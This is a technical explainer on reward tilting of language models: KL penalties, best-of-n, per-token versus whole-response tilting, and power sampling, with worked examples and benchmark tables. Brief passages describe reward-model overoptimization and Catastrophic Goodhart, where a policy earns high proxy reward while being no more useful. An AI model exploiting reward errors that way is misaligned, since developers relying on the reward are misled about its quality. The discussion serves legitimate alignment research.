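# Reward tilting per token, per step and over whole responses, and how mild optimization adds up

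## Reward tilting and the units it can be applied to

Reward tilting steers a language model by adjusting the probabilities it gives to its outputs, raising them where a separate score (the reward) is high and lowering them where it is low. The result stays close to what the model would have written without tilting. A standard method for fine-tuning chat models uses this idea, as does a family of methods that steer a model while it writes, without changing the model itself. Textbook descriptions treat a response as a single object, but a language model produces a response in pieces, so anyone applying the tilt has to decide which pieces to apply it to.

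The smallest pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one, the text grows by that token, and the computation runs again until the draw is a special token that ends the text. The probability of a complete response y with T tokens is therefore a product:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

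Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the notation omits. Suppose someone asks an assistant what to cook for six friends. If the model gives "Mushroom" a probability of 0.4 as the first word and "risotto" a probability of 0.5 after it, the reply "Mushroom risotto" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 (counting words as tokens and ignoring the end marker).

### The tilt formula

Let p be the base model, the language model before any reward enters, and let r(y) be the reward of response y. The tilted distribution is

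p_β(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The normalizer Z is a sum over all responses that makes the new probabilities total one. A smaller value of the positive constant β means a stronger tilt. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on training image-style generators from preferences, calls p_β the "reward-tilted distribution".

Here is the dinner question with only three possible replies and made-up rewards:

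| Reply | Reward | Base model | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef lasagne | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Chicken curry | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| Mushroom risotto | 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.972 |

Two quantities describe how far a tilt has moved the model. The density ratio belongs to a single output, and is its new probability divided by its old one. At β = 1 the risotto's density ratio is 0.53/0.20, or about 2.6. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) belongs to the whole distribution. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with outputs drawn from the new distribution q:

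KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y))

KL divergence is in nats when it uses natural logarithms. The tilt at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.32 nats from the base model, and without any tilt the divergence is zero.

An output's density ratio can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the base model gives an output a probability of one in a million, and a new model raises that to one in a thousand and shrinks everything else in proportion. The density ratio of that output is 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats because the new model still produces the output so rarely. A small KL divergence limits average change, but it can still allow a large increase in the probability of a rare output that may be harmful.

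### Why this formula and no other

The exponential looks arbitrary until one asks what it optimizes. Suppose the aim is to choose a distribution q that earns a high expected reward, with a penalty of β for each nat of distance from the base model:

J(q) = E_q[r] − β · KL(q‖p)

Both terms are averages over q, so they combine into one average, of r(y) − β · log(q(y)/p(y)). Now write r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β). The expression becomes −β times the logarithm of q(y) / (p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)), and the denominator in it is just Z · p_β(y). Hence

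J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖p_β).

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The tilted distribution is therefore the unique exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used method for training on human preferences, derives the tilt this way, and *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the identity.

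In the dinner example at β = 1, the unchanged base model scores 0.70. Always answering "risotto" gets the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, which leaves 0.39. The tilt scores 1.03, higher than both.

The identity also shows that any other distribution q scores exactly β · KL(q‖p_β) below the best score. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* to treat the optimization problem as approximate sampling. The proof assumes that any distribution over complete responses can be chosen. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a neural network with a fixed architecture may be unable to represent p_β. In that case, training finds an approximation at best.

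### Sampling from the tilt and maximizing the reward

Without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that a better reward would not fix it. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly, a model that gives the same answer every time no longer models varied text. They concede that a person who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output, but they reply that a full distribution still provides a usable measure of uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor.

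When a model samples from the tilted distribution, the reward determines how much probability good completions receive, and the base model determines how that probability spreads among the plausible ones. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes this division for diffusion language models, which write by refining a draft over many passes.

A more practical reason for restraint is that the reward is usually wrong somewhere. Developers often train a reward model to predict human judgments and then optimize against its predictions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated this with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model that stood in for the humans and supplied labels for training a second, proxy reward model. They tracked the gold score while optimizing the proxy and found that too much optimization can lower the gold score. OpenAI's post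 *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. That figure comes from the GPT-3 period, and there is no reason to expect it to be universal.

Mild optimization means improving a reward by a limited amount instead of maximizing it. A KL penalty is one way to set the limit, but it can fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The example of the one-in-a-million output suggests why. If an output's mistaken score is large enough, raising its probability slightly increases the expected reward a great deal but barely increases the KL divergence.

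### Best-of-n and the top fraction

Best-of-n also optimizes mildly, but without exponential weighting. It draws n responses from the base model, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities. A given response has only n chances to be drawn, so its density ratio cannot exceed n.

Papers usually quote its KL divergence from the base model as

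KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula comes from replacing each response's reward by its rank u, the fraction of base-model responses that score below it. If the reward varies continuously, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest of n such draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The original density was 1, so this new density is also the density ratio, and averaging its logarithm gives the formula. Best-of-4 comes to 0.64 nats and best-of-64 to 3.17. OpenAI points out that reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000, so it is hard to move far from the base model by accident with best-of-n.

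*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound, though the literature had treated it as an equality for years. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when selection always returns the better output. The formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

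Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the conditions for equality: the set of responses must be infinite, each response must have its own reward, and the reward's cumulative distribution under the base model must be continuous and strictly increasing. No model with a finite set of responses meets these conditions exactly, but the bound can still be very close. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, that is below 0.0005 nats. Drawing the same response twice makes the formula inaccurate, so it works for open-ended questions but fails for short factual ones. On "What is the capital of France?" they found it loose even at n of about 20. When the formula is wrong, it always overestimates drift.

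Selecting from a top fraction is simpler still. The method sets a reward threshold that a fraction w of the base model's responses meet, then draws responses until one meets it. Every response that meets the threshold becomes 1/w times as likely, every other response gets probability zero, and the KL divergence from the base model is exactly log(1/w). For the top tenth, this is 2.30 nats, compared with at most 1.40 for best-of-10, although both methods make any response at most 10 times as likely. A close relative in alignment research is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of its base distribution, which bounds the harm a wrong reward can do.

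Beirami and colleagues compared the tilt with best-of-n and top-fraction selection on a toy model with three outputs. The resulting distributions could differ a lot. But at the same KL divergence from the base model, best-of-n nearly matched the tilt in how often its output beat the base model's, and top-fraction selection did worse than both. Mroueh gives an upper bound that applies to any method. If the reward under the base model has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average reward can rise by at most σ · √(2·KL), which is two standard deviations at 2 nats.

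### Token, step, response, trajectory

The formula works for any set of alternatives that have probabilities and scores, so an "output" can be defined in different ways. In practice, outputs come in at least four sizes. The dinner request can illustrate all of them if we extend it to planning the meal and then arranging it.

A per-token tilt applies to the choice of each next token. If the assistant has written "For the main course I suggest", the tilt shifts probability from "beef" towards "mushroom". The sampler then rescales the probabilities, draws a token, and repeats the process for the next one. Each position has its own normalizer, and the reward function has to score an unfinished sentence.

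A step is larger than a token. It can be a line of reasoning or, here, one line of the plan, such as the complete choice of a main course. Blockwise best-of-n works at this size. The decoder draws n continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the best-scoring one, and continues from there. If the block is longer than the response, this is ordinary best-of-n. Rohatgi and colleagues use "action" to mean either a token or a chunk of tokens.

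A whole-response tilt reweights finished menus, with a single normalizer for all of them. Its reward can depend on things that no single line shows, such as the starter and the dessert needing the oven at the same time. This is the setting where the derivation above holds unchanged.

The largest unit is an agent's trajectory, the full record of a run. Here the assistant searches for recipes, reads a shop's stock list, orders the ingredients and messages the guests. The record contains both the agent's actions and the environment's replies, which the model did not write. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, did better with best-of-64 selection over whole trajectories than with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests that part of the reason may be that 64 attempts visited many more websites. Browsing is easy to repeat, but an agent that has already paid for the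 groceries cannot make 63 more attempts and keep the best.

Tilting each small unit in turn does not, in general, produce the same distribution as tilting the whole response once, unless the local scores account for how the rest of the response is likely to go, as a value function does. The size of the difference in practice is less clear. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing models during decoding, compared a version that normalizes at every token with the corresponding distribution over complete responses, and found that correcting for the difference barely changed the reward in its tests.

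Local tilts that are each mild can add up to strong optimization. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that when each tilt at most doubles the probability of any choice, the density ratio of the whole sequence can still reach 2^T after T choices, which is more than a million when T is 20.

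## Why tilting each token differs from tilting the whole response

The whole-response tilt gives a probability to every finished response, but a language model writes one token at a time. To sample from the tilt token by token, a decoder needs the probability of each next token under the tilt, given the text so far. That probability has an exact formula, which depends on every possible continuation as well as the token's own score.

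### The exact next-token rule

Let s be the text so far, x a candidate for the next token, and sx the text after adding x. The value function V(s) is the average tilt weight of the finished response when the base model continues from s:

V(s) = E_p[exp(r(y)/β) | y begins with s]

For a finished response, V is its tilt weight exp(r(y)/β). For the empty text, V is the average of this weight over all responses, which is the normalizer Z.

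Now add up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with s. Each one contributes p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so the sum is p(s) · V(s) / Z, where p(s) is the base model's probability of writing s. The sum for sx has the same form. Dividing it by the sum for s gives the probability of x under the tilt:

p_β(x | s) = p(x | s) · V(sx) / V(s)

V(s) is the same for every candidate x and only makes the probabilities sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore omit it and write each token's probability as proportional to its base probability times the value of the extended text. Multiplying the normalized probabilities along a complete response cancels every intermediate V and leaves the tilt formula, p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so sampling token by token with this rule matches the tilted distribution exactly.

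### What the naive rule leaves out

Suppose the total reward is a sum of token rewards r(s, x). Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that any total reward can be written this way, because all of it can be assigned to the last token.

V(sx) then has three factors: the weight of the rewards already earned in s, the weight of x's own reward, and the expected weight of the rewards still to come, F(sx). The rewards already earned are the same for every candidate, so they cancel. With ∝ for "proportional to", the exact rule becomes

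p_β(x | s) ∝ p(x | s) · exp(r(s, x)/β) · F(sx).

The naive per-token tilt drops F and rescales what is left:

q(x | s) = p(x | s) · exp(r(s, x)/β) / z(s), where z(s) = Σ p(x | s) · exp(r(s, x)/β).

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, call the missing factor the "future correction". Their reward is based on the ratio of an answer's probability after a prompt describing the reasoning as excellent to its probability after a prompt describing it as wrong. Although the logarithm of this ratio is a sum of one term per token, they prove that using the naive rule amounts to setting the future correction to 1 everywhere.

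Multiplying the naive probabilities along a response shows what this does to the joint distribution:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / (z(s₁) · z(s₂) · … · z(s_T))

Here s_t is the text before token t. The numerator is the same as in the whole-response tilt. The divisor there is a single number Z for all responses, while here it is a product of per-token normalizers that varies from one response to another. Hence

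q(y) / p_β(y) = Z / (z(s₁) · z(s₂) · … · z(s_T)).

Researchers call q locally normalized and p_β globally normalized. Both are proper distributions. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that if every next-token distribution is normalized, the distribution over sequences is too. We therefore can't detect that q is the wrong distribution by checking that it sums to one.

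### A two-token example

In this example, β = 1 and the first token is A or B, each with base probability 0.5. A has a reward of log 2 (0.69), and no reward follows it. B has a reward of 0, but the token after it has a reward of log 9 (2.20) or 0, with equal probability. The rewards are logarithms so that the tilt weights are whole numbers.

| Response | Total reward | Tilt weight | Base model | Whole-response tilt | Per-token tilt |
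|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| B, then high reward | 2.20 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| B, then no reward | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| *Expected total reward* | | | 0.90 | 1.61 | 1.12 |
| *KL from base, in nats* | | | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Under the exact rule, A has value 2 and B has the average of 9 and 1, which is 5. The normalizer is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, so A gets probability 1/3.5, or about 0.29. B gets the remaining 0.71, which its two continuations split 9 to 1.

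The per-token tilt gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of only 1, because B has received no reward yet. The normalizer is 1.5, so A gets a probability of 1/1.5, or 0.67. The continuations after B still split nine to one, but they share only a third of the probability.

The per-token normalizers multiply to 1.5 along A and to 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 along either path through B, while the whole-response tilt uses Z = 3.5 for every path. Per-token tilting therefore makes A 3.5/1.5 ≈ 2.33 times as likely as under the whole-response tilt, and each B path 3.5/7.5 ≈ 0.47 times as likely.

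From the table, the expected reward is 0.29 × 0.69 + 0.64 × 2.20 = 1.61 for the whole-response tilt and 0.67 × 0.69 + 0.30 × 2.20 = 1.12 for the per-token tilt. At β = 1, the log density ratio of a response is its reward minus the log of its divisor, so the KL divergence is the expected reward minus the average log divisor. For the whole-response tilt, this gives 1.61 − log 3.5 = 0.36. For the per-token tilt, the average log divisor is 0.67 × log 1.5 + 0.33 × log 7.5 = 0.94, so the KL divergence is 1.12 − 0.94 = 0.18.

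The per-token tilt earns less reward partly because it has moved only half as far from the base model. A whole-response tilt with β raised to about 1.43 has the same KL divergence, 0.18, and earns 1.40. So about 0.21 of the total shortfall of 0.49 comes from moving less far, and 0.28 comes from moving towards the wrong token.

A stronger per-token tilt does not help here. At β = 1/3, A's weight is 8 against B's 1, and the expected reward falls to 0.86, below the base model's 0.90. As β approaches zero, the per-token tilt always chooses A and earns 0.69, while the whole-response tilt always earns 2.20.

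### When the two tilts agree

The two distributions are identical exactly when the product of the per-token normalizers is the same for every response the base model can produce. For a single choice of token, this means that F(sx) is the same for every candidate x, so the prospects are equally good whichever token comes next.

Independent additive rewards meet this condition if all responses have the same length. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' test cases, every token is 0 or 1 with equal base probability, whatever came before, and each 1 multiplies the tilt weight by e. Every normalizer is then (1 + e)/2, about 1.86, and both tilts give 1 a probability of 0.73 at each position. But if the base model's probabilities depend on earlier tokens, as any language model's do, the normalizers will generally vary with the prefix even when the rewards are independent.

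The two tilts also differ when responses vary in length. Suppose every normalizer is 1.86 but some responses are five tokens longer than others. The per-token tilt divides the probabilities of the longer responses by an extra factor of 1.86⁵, or about 22, and the whole-response tilt does not.

At the last token the two rules always agree, because no reward can follow and F equals 1. In the example, both give the high-reward continuation after B a probability of 0.9. Tan and colleagues bound the gap at earlier positions. If no token reward exceeds m in size, the naive and exact probabilities of any set of next tokens differ by at most tanh((T − t) · m/β) at position t, where tanh rises from 0 towards 1. The bound shrinks towards the end of the response, but it is loose. For the first token of the A/B example, the bound is 0.98 and the actual gap is 0.38.

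The tilts can also be close without exactly meeting any of these conditions if competing tokens lead to similar prospects. This may be one reason the correction changed the reward so little in the PoEM tests.

### Rewards that arrive only at the end

Many rewards depend on the finished response, such as whether a program passes its tests or how a grader scores a complete essay. In this setting r(s, x) is zero for every token except the last, so every earlier normalizer is 1 and the naive rule samples those tokens from the base model. The tilt affects only the final token, when almost all of the response is already fixed.

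The naive per-token tilt therefore depends on when rewards arrive, even when the totals stay the same. Suppose A's reward of log 2 in the example arrives one token later, on a continuation that always follows A. The whole-response tilt does not change, because it depends only on totals. The per-token tilt now chooses A with probability 0.50 instead of 0.67, and its expected reward rises from 1.12 to 1.34 at almost the same KL divergence. The delay helps only because it removes a misleading early signal.

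Tilting each token by its immediate reward reproduces the whole-response tilt exactly if each token's reward is β · log(V(sx)/V(s)), which is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the token changes the value. In the example, A then gets −0.56 and B gets 0.36, followed by 0.59 or −1.61. Each response's total is its original reward minus the same constant, log 3.5, so the whole-response tilt doesn't change. The per-token normalizers all equal 1, so the per-token tilts multiply to give the whole-response tilt. Blondel and colleagues give a general form of this conversion between local and global scores. Dividing the reward this way requires knowing V.

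### Why the exact rule is hard to compute

V(sx) is an average over every way of finishing the response. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of correction for a tilt based on the model's own probabilities, and gives the number of terms as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the number of remaining tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 20 tokens to go, that is about 10⁹⁴ continuations for each candidate. The global normalizer Z is no easier to compute, since it is the value of the empty text.

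Some sequence models need much less computation. If the next token and its reward depend only on the previous token, all texts ending in the same token have the same future, so a program can compute that future once and reuse it. Blondel and colleagues find that the computation then scales with the length times the square of the vocabulary size. A large language model conditions on the entire text so far, so no two texts share a future in this sense and the program has nothing to reuse. The reverse conversion, from next-token scores to a score for a given sequence, scales only with the length times the vocabulary size.

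A decoder can also do without V by drawing complete responses from the base model and accepting each with probability proportional to its tilt weight, until it accepts one. In the example, it would always accept the response with weight 9, accept A with probability 2/9, and accept the worst response with probability 1/9, so it would need 9/3.5, or about 2.6, draws on average. This average equals the largest ratio between a response's probability under the tilt and its probability under the base model, which can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Rohatgi and colleagues show that with the exact value function, the computation needed for rejection at each token depends on the largest single-token ratio and grows only about linearly with length. A good value function can therefore save a great deal of computation. Since V is an average under the base model, a decoder can estimate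 it from sampled continuations, or a developer can train a scorer to predict it, but both estimates will contain errors.

### The soft Bellman equation

Reinforcement learning has a standard equation for choosing actions with later rewards in mind, and the exact next-token rule is a special case of it. Write U(s) = β · log F(s) for the value of what is still to come after s, in units of reward. The rule becomes a pair of equations:

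Q(s, x) = r(s, x) + U(sx)

U(s) = β · log Σ p(x | s) · exp(Q(s, x)/β)

Q is the immediate reward plus the value U of the resulting text, and the tilt chooses x with probability p(x | s) · exp((Q(s, x) − U(s))/β). For a finished response U is zero, so one can solve the equations backwards from the end. The recursion for U is the soft Bellman equation, with the base model as its reference distribution. As β goes to zero, U(s) approaches the largest Q among the tokens that the base model can produce, and the recursion becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) described the same limit for agents in general. Without the logarithms the recursion is linear, and each value is a weighted sum of the values one step later. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives this linear form, with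 a separate normalizer for every state.

In the A/B example, U after B is log 5, or 1.61, which lies between the base model's average reward after B, 1.10, and the best possible reward, 2.20. It is above the average because the tilt also favours the better continuation after B. Replacing U with the average would give A a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.29, so a score can include later rewards and still produce the wrong probabilities. At the start, U is log 3.5, or 1.25, which is the highest achievable value of expected reward minus the KL penalty.

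Blondel and colleagues derive the equation using only the chain rule of probability. Their energy-based models score complete sequences and normalize once, as the whole-response tilt does. They prove that every such model over sequences of bounded length corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and vice versa. To check the theory, they trained an energy-based model and a next-token model on synthetic data, with vocabularies and sequence lengths small enough to compute every normalizer. Both models reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training.

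This matters to the dispute over whether next-token training inherently makes language models short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues argue that a model at the optimum of this training already accounts for the value of future tokens, so any failure to plan must come from not reaching the optimum. But their proof treats the scores as a table whose entries can take any value. A real network has to work out the value of all possible continuations from the preceding text alone, and their paper leaves open how much harder that is to learn than a score for finished text.

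### Label bias

Researchers in speech recognition and parsing knew about this mismatch long before anyone tilted a chat model. A program that tags a sentence word by word, normalizing its scores at every word, passes all of a chosen tag's probability on to the tags that can follow, because their probabilities must total one. If the choice was poor, every continuation may score low after later words are read, but normalizing removes this information and the path keeps its probability. This problem is called label bias. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016), which cites discussions of it going back to 1991, notes that even an exact search over complete sequences does not fix it. In the A/B example, the same normalizing works against a good path, because B's continuations have an average weight of 5 and dividing by 5 removes the evidence in B's favour.

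Local normalization can also favour a prefix because few options follow it. A forced next step has probability one and leaves the path's probability unchanged, while a choice among many options splits the probability between them. *A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (2021) describes this effect in programs that translate sentences into formal expressions. It replaces the step probabilities with positive scores and normalizes once over the complete sequence. Because that normalizer is generally intractable, training starts from a locally normalized model.

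The 2016 paper also proves that globally normalized models can represent strictly more distributions than locally normalized ones when the score for each decision uses only the input up to that point. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) notes that standard sequence-to-sequence models read the entire input first, and that with a powerful enough encoder the two kinds are equally expressive in principle. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) reports that switching to global normalization significantly improved streaming speech recognition, where the model has to produce output before the rest of the input arrives.

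That condition matters for tilting too, because the naive tilt goes wrong by using scores that omit later rewards. The exact rule also normalizes at every token, so normalization alone doesn't cause the error. The 2024 book adds an empirical example of label bias in an autoregressive language model with no separate input. By the chain rule, such a model can in principle represent any distribution over sequences, so the label bias in that example must come from training or limited capacity.

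### What "per token" describes

A decoder that uses the exact value function samples exactly from the whole-response tilt, even though it chooses one token at a time, rescales at every position and never revises a choice. The naive decoder follows the same steps but samples from a different distribution. "Per token" therefore describes only how a method samples. How much of the future its scores include depends on the factor that multiplies the base probability, which may be the token's immediate reward, an estimate of V, or something in between.

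A fine-tuned model that samples one token at a time can, in principle, still follow the whole-response tilt. Blondel and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as fitting an autoregressive model to that tilt. If the fit were perfect, ordinary sampling from the tuned model would need no reward or value function at decoding time, because training would already have built V into its next-token probabilities. Dividing those probabilities by the base model's would give V(sx)/V(s) for every token.

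## The same mismatch in low-temperature and power sampling

A language model's own log-probability can serve as the reward. With r(y) = log p(y) and 1/β = α − 1, the tilted weight is

p(y) · exp((α − 1) · log p(y)) = p(y)^α.

Raising whole-response probabilities to a power α and rescaling them is therefore a whole-response tilt. Researchers call the result the power distribution. Setting α = 2 corresponds to β = 1, and α = 4, which most experiments use, corresponds to β = 1/3.

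This reward is a sum of one term per token, so it also has a naive per-token tilt, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales at every position. Decoders do this when the temperature is set to 1/α, a common way to make output less random. Comparing low-temperature sampling with the power distribution therefore tests local against global tilting without a reward model or any error in the reward. However, the experiments measure whether a response is correct, while log-probability measures how typical it is.

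### A power of a sum and a sum of powers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling differs from sampling from the power distribution. The base probability of reaching a token is the sum of the probabilities of all complete responses that pass through it. Low-temperature sampling raises this sum to the power α, while the power distribution raises the probability of each complete response to the power α before adding.

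Their example has two-token responses made of a and b, with probabilities of 0.40 for ab, 0.25 for ba, 0.25 for bb and zero for aa. These add up to 0.90, but only the ratios matter. At α = 2, the power distribution gives a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 to starting with a and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 to starting with b, so a is the more likely first token. Low-temperature sampling also gives a a weight of 0.16, but it gives b (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.25, so b is more likely.

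The difference is again the future correction F, which the naive per-token tilt omits. For the power distribution, Ji and colleagues write it as

ζ(sx) = Σ p(c | sx)^α,

where the sum runs over all completions c. If a token has N equally likely completions, ζ is N^(1−α). At α = 4, having two completions instead of one divides a token's weight by 8, and having ten divides it by 1,000. This matches Karan and Du's observation that the power distribution favours tokens with few but likely futures, while low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many unlikely ones. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, note that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token responses.

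Ji and colleagues illustrate why this could matter for reasoning. In their example, a model answering "2 + 2" starts either by planning (probability 0.4) or by guessing (0.6). It is right 95% of the time after planning and 55% of the time after guessing.

| Response | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then "4" | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, then "5" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
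| Guess "4" | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess "5" | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| *Total correct* | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The power distribution does better because the most likely complete response happens to be correct. If planning led to "5" 95% of the time, the power distribution would amplify that mistake just as strongly.

### Three ways to approximate the power distribution

Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings, which needs only ratios of target probabilities, in which the unknown normalizer cancels. Their decoder extends the response by 192 tokens at temperature 0.25, picks a random position, and regenerates everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under the target and how likely the decoder was to propose each. It repeats the regeneration and the accept-or-reject step ten times before adding the next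 192 tokens. For an average response of 679 tokens, the decoder generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and the total grows with the square of the response length.

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ(sx) by averaging p(c | sx)^(α−1) over continuations c sampled from the base model. Their decoder samples eight continuations for each of eight candidates at a time. Dividing one noisy estimate by a sum of others introduces a bias, which they reduce with a jackknife correction (recomputing the result with each continuation left out in turn). Without the correction, accuracy fell by 4.29% on average.

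In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) extend 64 partial responses, or particles, in parallel and periodically replace those with low weights by copies of those with high weights. Each new token x, drawn from a proposal distribution q, multiplies its particle's weight by p(x | s)^α / q(x | s). They prove that among proposals that do not look ahead, only sampling at temperature 1/α makes this factor the same for every possible next token. The factor then equals Σ p(x | s)^α, the per-token normalizer that low-temperature sampling divides out, so the weights multiply it back in.

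The next table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. As a reference, Karan and Du used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with models trained on other problems from the same source. The running times come from Azizi and colleagues, who took their estimate for Ji and colleagues' method from that group's own report.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Time relative to ordinary sampling |
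|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 47.8 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Metropolis–Hastings (Karan and Du) | 70.6 | 74.8 | 50.8 | 16–28 |
| Sampled continuations (Ji and colleagues) | 70.8 | 75.8 | – | 2.5–3.5 |
| Particles (Azizi and colleagues) | 71.5 | 76.1 | 51.4 | 1.5–3.1 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 78.5 | 40.6 | – |

Lowering the temperature alone accounts for 13.0 of the 20.8 points that Karan and Du gained on Qwen2.5-7B, 19.4 of 25.2 on the mathematics model, and 7.8 of 10.8 on Phi. Trying to sample globally adds between three and nine points across the three methods. The particle method has a short running time because a graphics processor handles its 64 responses in one batch, not because it computes little.

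The pattern is less regular outside mathematics. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Karan and Du's sampler beat low-temperature sampling by 6 to 15 points and also beat GRPO, which had trained only on mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it beat low-temperature sampling by 1.5 to 7 points. Ji and colleagues found the reverse on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, where low-temperature sampling scored 43.0% and their method scored 36.4%. In Azizi and colleagues' main comparison, their method had the highest accuracy of the training-free methods in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and all three exceptions were on GPQA.

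### Do the samplers reach their target?

All three methods sample the power distribution exactly with unlimited computation. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that with realistic amounts of computation, the methods simply keep likely text and discard the rest.

They ran Metropolis–Hastings for 400 steps and compared it with a greedy procedure that considers only the target probabilities. As α rose, the sampler came to behave like the greedy procedure, and its chains stalled instead of exploring. At α = 4, the estimate of ζ from sampled continuations averages cubed likelihoods, so a continuation whose log-likelihood is 10 nats higher than another's counts e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times as much. Real continuations can differ by far more than that, and the likeliest one determines the estimate. For the particle method,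 they tracked the effective sample size, which measures how many particles still carry appreciable weight. It fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the surviving particles shared only six distinct prefixes. The log-likelihoods of its outputs barely changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although the power distribution should shift towards likelier text.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a separate flaw in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*. The early-stopping implementation of Metropolis–Hastings regenerates text only up to the current length, so a response that has become shorter can never become longer again. The exact acceptance rule would reject such one-way moves, but the implementation can accept them. In their two-token example, the total variation distance to the target converges to one half, whereas with a fixed maximum length it converges to zero.

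If the samplers mostly select likely text, plain selection should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested two versions of plain selection. One is best-of-n among low-temperature samples, scored by average log-probability per token. The other runs 16 samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. They also fine-tuned the models to match the power distribution, using the KL-penalized objective with log-probability as the reward. The fine-tuned model always samples at temperature 1/α, so training only has to supply the missing factor ζ. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH500, then GPQA.

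| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-n | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Selection every 64 tokens | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Fine-tuned to the target | failed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

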